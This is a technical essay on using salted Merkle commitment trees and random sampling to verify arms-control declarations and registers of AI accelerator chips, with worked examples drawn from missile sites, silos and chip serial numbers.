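However, the inspectors' number shows only that a hash was calculated after the number was issued, not how current the inventory is. An official can copy a three-year-old inventory into a new record and add the number. An opening also proves only that the opened leaf and the hashes on its path to the root are fresh. The 18 supplied hashes could come from an older tree, for instance if a ministry had recalculated only the cells it expected to open. Inspectors therefore have to check for their number in every record the state opens, including those for empty cells.

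### Opening an empty cell

With a plain table of digests, a state can prove that a place is not on the list only by opening every record. In the grid tree, a particular valley corresponds to only one leaf. The inspecting party works out the key from the valley's coordinates, and the state opens the leaf at the end of that path. If the record lists no site and hashes up to the published root, the inspecting party has proof that the valley is not on the list. The state cannot substitute another empty cell, because the path would be wrong, or keep a second record for the valley, because the leaf holds only one.

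The proof covers only the declaration, so a government could still have built a secret missile store in the valley. Philippe and colleagues propose a special inspection to determine what is there. If inspectors found a store, the proof of absence would be evidence against the government.

Every cell needs its own salt so that opening an empty cell does not reveal what its neighbours contain. Inspectors already know the coordinates and their own random number, and "no site" is easy to guess, so if cells shared a salt, opening one would let inspectors test that guess on the others.

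Without salts, a single opening would reveal much more than one cell. The first supplied hash is the leaf of an adjacent cell, which for Yongbyon is the cell one minute to the south. The next hash covers two cells, the one after that four, and so on. An inspector could compute what each hash would be if all the cells under it were empty, then compare the result with the hash supplied. If the first seven matched, the inspector would know that another 127 cells were empty. The first mismatch would be more damaging, because it would show that a particular small block contained a site.

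A single salt for all the empty cells would fail too, because the state would reveal the salt the first time it opened one of them. Separate salts for all 151,200 cells take up only about 5 megabytes. The state could avoid storing them by deriving them from one master key, but anyone who stole the key could identify every empty cell and so locate every site.

### Weapons that move

Philippe and colleagues designed the scheme for a freeze in which North Korea would stop producing fissile material and weapon components, place its existing weapons in monitored storage and agree not to move anything between sites. Satellites could watch for movements, and inspectors could tag the items at each site they visited.

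The freeze is essential because a leaf describes a place at one moment. Without it, a state could show inspectors the same missiles at two sites, as it could with untagged warheads. Tags would prevent this, but not the use of undeclared missiles that inspectors had never seen. A state could keep those on the road and park them in cells it had already shown to be empty. The Inspection Study Group had the same problem with a few zones, and here it applies to thousands of cells.

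Satellites would help less with mobile launchers than with buildings. They pass over at intervals and cannot show what is inside a tunnel or a covered lorry. The Inspection Study Group thought in 1962 that American intelligence could probably assess Soviet declarations about fixed launch sites, but it singled out mobile land-based launchers as a weakness. Satellite coverage has improved greatly since then, but a launcher that spends most of its time under a roof is still hard to follow.

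A freeze also removes the protection that mobile missiles get from moving, and cryptography cannot restore it. These missiles survive an attack because they are no longer where the enemy last saw them. If North Korea stops moving them, a satellite picture from the first week shows where they will be for as long as the freeze lasts, even if their cells stay sealed.

In 1960, Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard, suggested a way to limit this exposure. As Crawford and colleagues summarise his proposal, nuclear forces would stand still only while inspectors counted them, perhaps twice a year. All aircraft would be grounded and counted first, and inspectors would stay at the airfields so that nobody could fly missiles out of a region before it was counted. Missiles would then be counted region by region, leaving the rest of the force free to move. The same timetable could work with a sealed grid,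 but the state would have to seal a new declaration for each count.

AI chips would be easier to seal in one respect, because a large cluster depends on its power supply and cooling, so its owner cannot relocate it overnight and keep using it. But the chips themselves fit in a lorry. Operators also routinely replace failed chips, and a complete ban on movement would soon stop these repairs, so an agreement would need rules for recording replacements.

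### Sites larger and smaller than a cell

A grid works poorly for the many military sites that do not fit inside one cell. A runway 2.5 kilometres long is longer than the diagonal of a one-minute cell, so every airfield of that size crosses at least one boundary. If the state lists the airfield only under the cell that contains its headquarters, the cell containing the far end of the runway will appear empty when it is opened. An inspector with a photograph of aircraft parked there would take this for a lie, and the state would reply that it had declared the base under the neighbouring cell.

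The parties therefore need a rule before anyone computes the tree. They could require a record in every cell that a site touches, with one main record for the inventory and references to it in the others. Inspectors would then get a true answer for any part of the site, and nobody would count the same weapons twice. Opening one of these cells would reveal where the rest of the site was, but inspectors who knew about part of an airfield would have little need of the tree to find the rest.

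The opposite problem arises when two sites share a cell. If one record covers both, opening it for one site exposes the other. This would be common with data centres. In Ashburn, Virginia, several companies run them within a kilometre or two of one another, so opening a record for one company could disclose a competitor's chips. A finer grid would separate most of them, but more buildings would cross cell boundaries. Alternatively, the leaf for a crowded cell could be the root of a small tree with a separate record for each building. That tree would need a standard size, or its shape would show how many buildings the cell contained.

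### What a rival already knows

A rival looking for North Korea's sites can discount most of the 151,200 cells from the start. More than two-thirds are outside the country, and many of the rest are mountainsides without roads. Satellite images narrow the search further. Salts prevent the rival from testing its suspicions against the leaves, but they don't make those suspicions less accurate.

Proofs of absence can make a rival's target list more accurate. Suppose a rival has a list of 300 suspicious places and correctly believes that it includes all 150 real sites, so each place has a one in two chance of being a site. If the state then proves, without opening any site, that 100 of the places are empty, the remaining 200 still include all 150 sites, and the chance for each rises to three in four. The state therefore has a reason to limit how many places the rival may ask about, even when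 every answer would be "no site".

Satellites can find large data centres anyway, so for those a seal would mainly protect the inner record, which lists the chips.

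## A commitment tree for accelerator serial numbers

Identifying the chips inside a data centre takes a register of individual chips as well as a sealed address. Researchers have been proposing such registers since 2023. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests a directory that ties each chip's unique ID to its owner. A group of governments would follow silicon wafers from the factory through cutting and packaging to the final buyer, and if any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and inspectors would check the directory by examining chips at random.

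In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sketched a matching duty for states to tell an international body which AI chips they had, with the location, specifications and unique identifier of each. Baker offered this as an illustration, not a policy suggestion.

### Registers in proposals and in law

The idea has since become standard. Koopmanschap and Barten found a register of chip locations in seven of eight proposals for international AI agreements. They count *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) as the exception, although it too describes a central registry of each chip's owner, transfers, place of use and declared purpose. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives another reason for a register. Inspectors who check random chips for signs of tampering need to know which chips each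 party owns and, ideally, where it keeps them.

Building a register looks feasible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates it as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Older chips are harder to register than new ones. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, some of which governments might never locate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is slightly more hopeful and suggests that the owners and locations of perhaps many existing chips could be verified retroactively.

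These registers are meant to be accurate and hard to alter, but not secret from the body that runs them. According to Ansari, the 2025 proposal for a central registry would record serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can edit unnoticed. This protects entries from alteration but doesn't hide them from anyone who can read the ledger. Baker thought states could accept disclosing where their data centres are, because nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities and the superpowers exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. That argument is reasonable for locations but much weaker for customer lists, which those agreements did not require.

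No US law requires a register of AI chips, and international registers have only been proposed. The closest bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to equip AI chips with a way to show whether they have been diverted. A House committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site as one of about four options the Commerce Department could choose. If it chose location signals sent by the chips, the law would not require an inventory.

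The semiconductor industry's association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements potentially infeasible, but Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) named the act as one of three chip bills likely to join the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last lawmaker who had to agree cleared three chip-export bills for the package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act may be one of them, but even if it passes, it will cover only chips in foreign countries.

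### A Merkle tree at the factory

One published proposal puts chip identifiers in a Merkle tree. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya urges TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of almost all advanced AI chips, to commit to its record of every chip it has made. Modern chips have an electronic chip ID (ECID), which the factory writes into the silicon by blowing microscopic fuses. The ECID typically encodes the production lot, wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package.

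TSMC would build a tree over these IDs and publish a new root each time it added a batch, without revealing the size of the batch. An insider could then not secretly delete chips from the record to help smugglers, because the altered record would not match the root. nacicankaya wants TSMC to do this soon, because once an AI agreement is in dispute, people will suspect that somebody pressured TSMC to change its records, and a root published years earlier would help answer them.

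TSMC's tree would establish which chips exist, but not who owns them or where they are. No published design appears to seal that information chip by chip, so the tree described below is new. It adapts the nuclear designs, taking separately sealed records from the National Research Council committee and fixed positions from Philippe and colleagues' grid.

### Six fields and six salts

A useful record for one accelerator has about six fields, and few people need to see all of them.

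| Field | Example | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 16540230 | An inspector standing in front of the chip |
| Model | H100 | An inspector adding up computing power |
| Site | Data centre 12, hall 3 | An inspector planning a visit |
| Owner | A leasing company | An official tracing a resale |
| Customer | An AI developer that rents the chip | An investigator looking into a banned training run |
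| Status | Running | An inspector checking on retired chips |

The declaring party hashes each of a chip's six fields with a separate salt, then hashes the six resulting commitments together to get the chip's leaf. To show where a chip is, the party reveals the serial number, the site and their two salts, along with the unopened commitments for the other four fields. The inspector can then compute the leaf but cannot tell who rents the chip.

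Each field in a record needs its own salt. If the fields shared one, opening any of them would reveal it, and the others have few plausible values. For example, if 300 companies in the world rent accelerators in bulk, an inspector with the salt could hash all 300 names and identify the customer in well under a second. Separate salts for a million chips take up only 192 megabytes.

### A million chips

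A tree with 20 levels has 1,048,576 leaves, enough for a country with a million accelerators. To open one chip, the declaring party supplies one hash per level, or 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, for a total of 640 bytes. Building the tree takes about eight million hash calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds. A single tree for all 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world would need 25 levels, and the hashes for each chip would total only 800 bytes.

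The tree is easier to use if its branches correspond to sites. Suppose the million chips are spread over 64 data centres, none with more than 16,384 chips. Each site gets a 14-level subtree, and the 64 site roots become the bottom row of a six-level tree under the national root. A campus with 100,000 chips can use seven subtrees.

This arrangement lets companies keep information such as customer lists secret from their own government. Each operator can build the subtree for its site, keep the records and salts, and send the ministry only a 32-byte site root, which the ministry joins with the others. If an operator loses its salts, only the commitments for its own site become impossible to open.

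When inspectors want to confirm that a particular chip belongs at the site they are visiting, they receive the following items.

| Item | Size |
|---|---|
| The serial number and the site | About 50 bytes |
| The salts for those two fields | 64 bytes |
| The commitments for the four closed fields | 128 bytes |
| The hashes from the chip's leaf up to the site root | 14 × 32 = 448 bytes |
| The hashes from the site root up to the national root | 6 × 32 = 192 bytes |

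Inspectors need 23 hash calculations to compute the leaf and work up through the 20 levels to the national root. They need the six upper hashes only once per visit, so the path for each further chip at the same site is 448 bytes instead of 640.

### Guessing serial numbers

Serial numbers are easy to guess because they follow formats. Suppose a rival knows that a chip's ID consists of a six-character lot code, one of 25 wafers and one of about 60 positions on the wafer. Six letters or digits allow 2.2 billion lot codes, so there are about 3.3 trillion possible IDs. Without salts, a computer that tries ten billion hashes a second could check all of them against a declaration in about five and a half minutes.

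Some rivals would not have to guess serial numbers, because the manufacturer knows the number of every chip it has sold and its home government can demand the sales records. With unsalted hashes, that government could check each number against a foreign declaration and learn which chips were in it, including any smuggled ones.

*Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets* (2026), a design for trading electricity between neighbours, also salts each member's account balance for the same reason. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) recommends storing a hash of each chip's ID on a blockchain instead of the ID itself, "for enhanced security". An unsalted hash would provide that security only if the IDs were too irregular to guess.

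Publishing only the root, as nacicankaya suggests, avoids the problem until somebody opens a leaf. nacicankaya does not mention salts, and without them the first opening could expose TSMC's yield, the proportion of chips that work, which is among the figures chipmakers guard most closely. The hashes on the path cover neighbouring leaves. If the list is in production order, those leaves are other chips from the same wafer. If it also includes only working chips, a rival could try different combinations of neighbouring positions until the hashes matched, and so learn which positions were missing because their chips had failed tests. A random salt in each leaf would prevent this attack with almost no extra computation or storage.

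### Two records for one chip

Within each site's subtree, the declaring party has to decide which chip goes in which position. Random order reveals the least, because adjacent chips then have no particular connection. If chips are listed in order of delivery, two adjacent leaves probably belong to the same purchase, so inspectors who open both learn something about how the owner buys chips.

But random order allows the same duplicate-record fraud as a padded table of warheads. Suppose an owner has moved a chip to a secret site. The owner seals one record listing the chip as scrapped and another listing it as running at the secret address. In an ordinary audit, the owner opens the first record. If inspectors discover the secret site, the owner opens the second and points out that it declared the chip from the start.

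The binding property does not prevent this, because the owner has made two commitments and opens each to the message it contains.

The fraud leaves the declaration with more records than the owner has chips, but the tree has room to hide the extra records. If the country has a million chips, a tree with 1,048,576 leaves has 48,576 to spare, enough for a second record for almost 5% of the chips. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice by comparing records. If the owner had filled every spare leaf this way and inspectors opened 1,000 leaves at random, they would have about a 4% chance of seeing both records for at least one chip.

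Sorting the leaves by serial number helps a little, because it would put two records for one chip next to each other and let the owner prove that a number was missing. In the toy example with chips 417, 418 and 562, the owner would prove that it had not declared chip 500 by opening the adjacent leaves for 418 and 562.

Inspectors cannot check that the whole list is sorted unless they open all of it. An owner could put the record for chip 500 in the wrong place and still appear to prove its absence by showing that 418 and 562 are adjacent. Each proof of absence also reveals two serial numbers that the inspectors did not ask about. A chip's place in a sorted list also reveals how many lower-numbered chips the owner has.

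A zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, could fix the first of these problems. Here it would prove that every serial number in the sealed list is larger than the one before it. The electricity-trading design uses such proofs to show that payments are consistent with sealed meter data. A proof covering a million records would require much more computation, and nobody has published one for a chip register.

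### A fixed position for every serial number

The surer solution is to give every possible serial number exactly one position, as Philippe and colleagues did for map squares. An owner then cannot record the same chip twice, and can prove that a number is not in the declaration by opening that number's position to show that it is empty.

Whether the grid method works for chips depends on the length of the serial numbers. Eight-digit numbers allow 100 million possibilities. A tree with a separately salted leaf for each would have 27 levels and need 3.2 gigabytes of salts, which is practical. The 3.3 trillion possible IDs built from lots, wafers and positions would need about 100 terabytes of salts, nearly all for chips that do not exist.

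In a sparse Merkle tree, the declaring party hashes each serial number into a 256-bit number, whose bits give the path from the root to that chip's leaf. The tree has 2²⁵⁶ leaves, far more than any computer could store. But all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, so the declaring party computes that hash once for each height and stores only the branches that contain chips.

A full path through this tree has 256 hashes, or about 8 kilobytes. In a tree with a million chips, only about 20 of those hashes come from branches that contain other chips. The rest are standard hashes for empty branches, which the inspector can calculate without help. The declaring party therefore sends only the 20 real hashes and 32 bytes marking their positions, about 670 bytes in total. A proof of absence is the same size and leads to an empty leaf.

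The standard hashes leak some information, because anyone who sees a path learns that certain branches are empty. These branches typically cover about a millionth of the tree. A rival with a list of 20 million serial numbers can work out where each one would go. About 20 will fall in the empty branches, so the rival learns that the declaration leaves out those chips. After 1,000 openings, it can rule out about 20,000.

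The declaring party can stop this by scrambling the positions with a verifiable random function, which works like a hash with a secret key. The key's owner can prove that it calculated one serial number's position correctly without letting anyone else calculate the positions of others. A rival would still see empty branches but wouldn't know which chips they correspond to. WhatsApp combines a tree with a verifiable random function in a similar way for a directory of its users' encryption keys. The declaring party has to publish the matching public key along with the root, since otherwise it could switch keys later and claim that a chip belonged in a different position.

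Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian published a stricter solution in 2003, the zero-knowledge set. Its owner can prove that a number is or is not in the set without revealing anything else, not even the size of the set. The owner closes each empty branch with a special kind of commitment and leaves the branch unfinished. When someone asks about a number in that branch, the owner extends it down to an empty leaf. The commitment allows the owner to extend the branch only to prove absence, so the owner cannot add a forgotten chip there.

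This privacy makes the proofs larger, at tens of kilobytes each, because they have to cover all 256 levels. Skipping the empty levels would reveal where they are. The 2003 version also relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve, allowing an owner to forge proofs. A sparse tree with scrambled positions reveals only slightly more, so it looks like the better choice for a declaration that may have to last decades.

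### An index beside the site tree

In a tree arranged by serial number, neighbouring leaves come from all over the country, so the declaring party could not open one data centre as a single branch. Arranging the tree by site would solve this, but it would let an owner declare the same chip at two sites.

The parties could use both trees. The site tree would contain the full records, and the sparse tree would serve as an index, with the leaf for each serial number giving only the site and slot of its record. The government would hash the two roots together and hand over the result. Inspectors would accept a record only if the index points to it. An owner could still seal a second record for a chip in the site tree, but it would be worthless because the index has only one entry per chip. Checking both trees roughly doubles the path data, to about 1.3 kilobytes per chip.

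The index somewhat reduces the operators' privacy. Whoever builds it has to know every serial number in the country and its slot, so operators could no longer send the ministry just a site root. They could still withhold the customer, owner and status fields. If they withheld serial numbers too, each company would need its own index, and two companies could then declare the same chip.

The same gap exists between countries. Two states could each seal a record for the same chip if it crossed their border, and both trees would be internally consistent. Inspectors would notice the duplicate only if they asked both states about that serial number.

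### What the shape of the tree gives away

Even with perfect salts, the length of a path reveals roughly how large the tree is. If a site's subtree is only as deep as it needs to be, and it has nine levels, the site has between 257 and 512 chips. Opening a single chip at a small military cluster would reveal the cluster's size to within a factor of two. The number of levels above the site roots gives a similar range for the number of sites.

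Giving every site a subtree of the same size, as in the example with 14 levels, removes this clue. The site with 300 chips then has 16,384 leaves, of which 16,084 are salted commitments to an empty slot. Even with 1,000 sites of that size, the salts for the empty slots would occupy about half a gigabyte. The owner could save space by replacing each large empty branch with one random value, but could then never open a leaf inside that branch. An inspector who picked such a leaf would suspect the owner of hiding a chip there.

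Empty slots also make random draws less efficient. At the site with 300 chips, fewer than 2% of the slots are occupied, so inspectors would need about 55 draws to reach one chip. The draws would also gradually reveal the number of chips, which the padding was meant to hide. After 1,000 draws, inspectors would have found about 18 chips and could estimate the total at 300, give or take 70. An owner that wants to keep the number secret has to insist that inspectors start from chips they can see, not from slots in the tree. But inspectors in the hall can count the chips, so the padding mainly protects sites they have not yet visited.

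### Estimating output from a few serial numbers

During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured tanks. Their estimate for August 1942 was 327 tanks. German records later showed 342, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. The same method works on accelerators if a manufacturer numbers them in sequence.

Suppose inspectors have opened five records for one model, and the serial numbers are 212,408, 377,190, 534,826, 698,011 and 851,340. If numbering starts at 1 and the five are a random selection, the best estimate of the total is the largest number plus the average gap between the numbers, which is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1 for a largest number *m* and *k* observations. Here it gives 851,340 + 170,268 − 1 = 1,021,607. If the manufacturer had made a million chips, a rival who saw these five numbers could have estimated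 the total to within about 2%.

That would be a lucky result, but a few more openings make a similar one likely. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) when the true total is a million.

| Serial numbers opened | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|
| 5 | 169,000 (17%) |
| 20 | 48,000 (5%) |
| 100 | 10,000 (1%) |

An analyst who does not know where the numbering starts can use the difference between the smallest and largest serial numbers instead. For the five chips above, that gives about 958,000.

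If the manufacturer assigned the serial numbers and the owner's chips come from throughout the production run, the estimate is of the manufacturer's total output. A state that makes its own accelerators has the most to lose from this, because its output limits how fast it can build new data centres. If the owner instead registers the chips under its own sequential asset tags, a handful of openings is enough to estimate the size of its fleet, even if it padded the tree carefully.

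The easiest remedy is to open only the model and the site, leaving the serial number unopened. Inspectors could then confirm that the declaration includes an H100 in hall 3, but not that it includes the particular chip they are inspecting. For new chips, manufacturers could encrypt sequential serial numbers with a secret key before printing them. The manufacturers could still decrypt the numbers for repairs and warranty claims, but the digits would look random to outsiders.

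This does not help with the millions of chips already in use. Owners could attach new labels with random numbers, but if each label took two minutes, a million chips would take about 33,000 hours of work, or 18 people for a year. The new numbers would also have no connection to the manufacturer's sales records unless somebody kept a table linking the two, and that table would need protection too.

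Labels cannot hide the ECID either, because the factory has fused it into the silicon. This makes it a much better safeguard against swapped chips than a sticker, but anyone who reads it may learn the chip's lot, wafer and position on the wafer. An electronic reader could check the ID without displaying it. The owner would enter the salt for that field, and the reader would take the ID from the chip, compute the commitment and show the inspector only whether it matched the one in the record. The owner would have to trust the reader not to store the IDs, and the inspecting party would have to trust it not to report a match for any chip it was given.

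## Sampled inspections and the confidence they give

Inspectors cannot examine a million chips one by one, and the owner would not want to open a million records for them, so they can check a random sample instead. If a few hundred records all turn out to be true, it is unlikely that many of the others are false. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of a chip register for this reason. It argues that a data centre capable of frontier training needs so many chips that auditors would probably find evidence of diversion without checking them all. Their chance of finding it depends on how they draw the sample and how they inspect each chip in it.

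### From a record to a chip

Nobody has published an inspection procedure for a sealed chip register, but existing procedures for warheads and exported chips supply most of the steps. Suppose a data centre has 12,000 accelerators, and the owner handed over a root covering all of them the day before the inspection.

1. The owner freezes the site. Loading bays close and technicians leave failed chips where they are, though working chips can keep running.
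2. The two sides draw leaf numbers at random.
3. For each leaf, the owner reveals the serial number, model and location, and the inspectors check the opening against the root.
4. The inspectors go to that location, read the chip's identifier and confirm that the chip works.
5. The inspectors log the result. The report that Avellar and Grunewald propose for export inspections would list the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies, the explanations for them and recommendations for further action. Time-stamped photographs would support it.

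The freeze on moving chips has to begin before the sample is drawn. Otherwise an owner who learned that a missing chip was in the sample could bring one in from another site. For the same reason, the inspectors should be in the building when the owner opens the records, so that the owner has minutes rather than days to prepare a deception.

Some chips will have moved since the owner sealed the list. For warheads, the National Research Council committee would require prompt notice of the new location and status of anything moved since the last declaration. For chips, inspectors should receive that notice before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, an owner could explain any missing chip by claiming it had recently moved.

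### From a chip to a record

The inspectors then reverse the procedure, as Garwin proposed for tanks. They pick a chip they find at the site, and the owner has to produce its record. To keep a guide from steering their choice, they can number every rack position on the floor plan, including those in storerooms, and draw positions at random.

| What the owner has done | Starting from records | Starting from the floor |
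|---|---|---|
| Sold a chip but kept its record | Can catch it | Misses it |
| Installed an extra chip with no record | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Recorded the wrong model | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Recorded a chip at one site and kept it at another declared site | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Hidden chips at an undeclared site | Misses it | Misses it |

The agreement determines which direction deserves more effort. Export inspectors are mainly looking for chips that have left, so they should start from the records. Under a cap on computing power, an owner is more likely to hold too many chips, and inspectors can find the extra ones only by starting from the floor.

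### How many to check

Let *p* be the fraction of records that are false, and suppose for now that inspectors recognise a false record whenever they check one. A random record is true with probability 1 − *p*. In a large register, the chance that *n* random records are all true is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This slightly understates the inspectors' chances, because they would not check the same record twice. Each true record they set aside leaves a higher proportion of false ones among the rest. If *M* of *N* records are false, the first draw is true with probability (N − M)/N, the second with probability (N − M − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. The exact result is

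P = 1 − (N − M)/N × (N − M − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − M − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The National Research Council committee applied both formulas to a hypothetical country that declares four warheads on each of 500 missiles but has put eight on 100 of them, giving it 2,400 warheads instead of 2,000. If inspectors check ten missiles at random, their chance of finding at least one with extra warheads is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%, by the first formula and 89.5% by the exact one. Another ten inspections the next year raise the chance to 99%.

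A cheating country is harder to catch if it concentrates its extra warheads on fewer missiles. If each missile could carry 12 warheads, the country could put all 400 extra ones on 50 missiles, and the chance of catching it in the first year would fall to 65%.

Garwin's figure for tanks is also accurate. He wrote that if the first 23 items found in a random search are all in the declared table, inspectors have verified a battalion's holdings to within 10%, with 90% confidence. If a battalion declares 200 tanks but has 220, one tank in 11 is missing from the table, so the first formula gives 1 − (10/11)²³, or 88.8%. The exact formula, for 23 different tanks out of 220, gives 90.1%.

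For chips, suppose that 1% of the records are false and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

| Records in the register | False records | Openings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 189 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 16,384 | 164 | 296 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

In a large register, the number of records inspectors must open depends much more on the fraction that are false than on the register's size. For a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, a good rule of thumb is to divide three by that fraction. If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors need to open about 2,995.

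Sampling is therefore much better at finding large diversions than small ones. If 100,000 of the million chips on a register are missing, 29 random openings give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, which supports the case for random audits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, however, covers any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to check about 171,000 chips to have the same chance of detecting that 16 were missing from that register.

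### What a clean inspection says about the owner

These percentages are the chance of catching an owner who cheats. As the National Research Council committee pointed out, the probability that an owner who passes inspection is honest also depends on how likely cheating seemed beforehand. If *C* is the probability of compliance before the inspection and *P* is the chance of detecting a violation, the probability of compliance after a clean inspection is C / (1 − P(1 − C)).

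In the missile example, a clean report would raise an analyst's confidence that the country was complying from 90% to 99%. An analyst who started at 50% would reach 90%, and one who started at 20% would reach only 70%. Two officials can therefore read the same clean report and still disagree about whether to sign the next agreement.

### Fifty halls

The formulas assume that every record is equally likely to be sampled, but travel costs give inspectors a reason to sample unevenly. Suppose an owner has 50 halls in different cities, each with 1,000 chips, and 500 of the 50,000 records are false. A random sample of 299 records has a 95% chance of including a false one, but it would contain an average of about six chips per hall, so the inspectors would have to visit nearly every hall.

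Inspectors could make 300 checks much more cheaply by visiting five halls and checking 60 chips in each, but they would probably miss false records concentrated in one hall. If all 500 false records are for chips in the same hall, the inspectors find them only if they visit that hall, and the chance of that is five in 50, or 10%. Once there, they would almost certainly find the problem, since half the chips would be gone. Checking more chips in the other halls would not help. To have a 95% chance of finding the false records, the inspectors would have to visit 48 halls.

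Repeated visits only slowly raise the chance of finding the bad hall. If the inspectors pick five halls at random from the full list each month, they have a 65% chance of finding it within ten months and need 29 months to reach 95%. If they instead crossed off each hall after visiting it, they would cover every hall in ten months, but the owner would know which halls were safe to empty.

Inspectors can do better than random sampling if they have information about where to look. The National Research Council committee suggested concentrating on sites where intelligence points to suspicious activity, and on bunkers that the owner has declared empty or nearly empty, because those have the most room for undeclared weapons. The equivalent for chips would be a hall with far more power and cooling than its declared chips need.

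A sealed register is another option, because inspectors can open a record without traveling. They can draw 299 records from across all 50 halls, then look for a cheaper way to check most of the chips than visiting them.

### Drawing the sample fairly

Selecting the sample at random protects both sides, provided that neither controls the selection. An owner who chose the sample could pick records it knew to be true, while inspectors who chose it could use inspections to explore sites that interested their intelligence services.

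Two parties that distrust each other can use a commitment to draw a number together. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Manuel Blum described a version for flipping a coin by telephone. Suppose a register has a million records. The owner secretly picks 734,118 and gives the inspectors a salted hash of it. The inspectors announce their own number, 402,377, and the owner then reveals its number and salt. The two numbers add up to 1,136,495, and subtracting a million gives 136,495, so the owner opens that record.

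The inspectors picked their number without knowing the owner's, and the owner could not change its number afterwards, so the result is random if either side picked at random. To draw a larger sample, the parties can generate one very long number this way and feed it into a public formula that produces all 299 positions. The owner's one remaining advantage is that it learns the result first and could refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes the outcome. The rules should therefore count failure to reveal the number as a failed inspection.

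A state without a treaty partner has nobody to help it draw the random sample. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, the 2025 UNIDIR report, Patton and Podvig suggest using public random numbers that nobody can predict and anyone can look up later. The University of Chile runs a suitable "beacon", a service that regularly publishes a 512-bit random number generated from sources that include earthquake signals and Santiago public transport data. The EuroMillions lottery would also work. The state has to publish its sealed list first and say in advance which beacon output or lottery draw it will use. Combining two unrelated sources would guard against a dishonest operator.

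### Showing that silos are empty

In Patton and Podvig's main example, a state promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in its 300 silos. It publishes a list of all 300. It also makes a private list of 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each entry and publishes the 200 resulting hashes.

Every six months, a beacon number selects two of the hashed entries and one of the two silos they describe. The state reveals both entries and must show the next day that the selected silo is empty. In the worked example, the number published at 19:30 UTC on 17 June 2025 selects lines 142 and 138, which turn out to be silos E-15 and D-96, and the state has to show that D-96 is empty.

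Seeing into a silo from orbit is difficult, even with commercial images that show details as small as 30 centimetres. The state could light the interior. It could also leave the lid open for a long time, which would suggest the silo is empty because a state would be unlikely to leave a missile and its warheads exposed to the weather. Or it could livestream the opening and leave a painted pattern beside the silo so that satellites can confirm the location later. Patton and Podvig outline a field experiment to test these methods, ideally at one of the roughly 50 American silos believed to be empty.

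The scheme reveals very little, at most 20 demonstrated silos in ten years, but it also builds confidence slowly. Suppose the state has 150 missiles and lists 50 loaded silos as empty. A quarter of the entries are then false, so each demonstration has a one-in-four chance of exposing a false entry. The chance of exposure reaches 68% after two years and 94% after five.

Patton and Podvig argue that the state would have to unload 50 missiles before each demonstration and reload them afterwards, which others would probably notice. But a state willing to risk having one of those silos selected could leave the missiles in place. Patton and Podvig also say that one day's notice is too short for the state to remove a missile from the selected silo. But they estimate that removing the warheads would take at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a fast crew might finish within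 the day, and a shorter notice period would be safer.

A more careful cheat would avoid false entries by listing 50 of its 150 empty silos twice. Every entry would then lead to an empty silo. Patton and Podvig have the state open two entries to guard against this, but they acknowledge that the chance of finding a duplicate is small. With 50 duplicates, two random entries would name the same silo about once in 400 demonstrations, or once in 200 years. If observers compared all the openings over ten years, their chance of finding a duplicate would rise to roughly 80%, but only if the state kept the same list. Under the scheme, the state can issue a new list at any time.

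Giving each of the 300 silos its own leaf, as in the grid for North Korea, would rule out duplicates. But if the state had 100 missiles, about one opening in three would reveal a loaded silo.

The worked example also uses random numbers of only ten digits, so a rival could identify the empty silos within minutes by guessing. It shortens the hashes to eight characters, so the state could quickly find a different silo that matched a published hash. A real declaration would need longer random numbers and longer hashes.

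### Copied labels

The arithmetic so far assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If they recognise one only half the time, finding a 1% violation takes 598 openings instead of 299, and if they never do, no sample is large enough.

The alleged Super Micro scheme shows how inspectors who read only serial-number stickers could be deceived. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers, and that cameras filmed one defendant and an accomplice using a hair dryer to move the stickers (Fortune, 2026). *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the relabelling came before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025.

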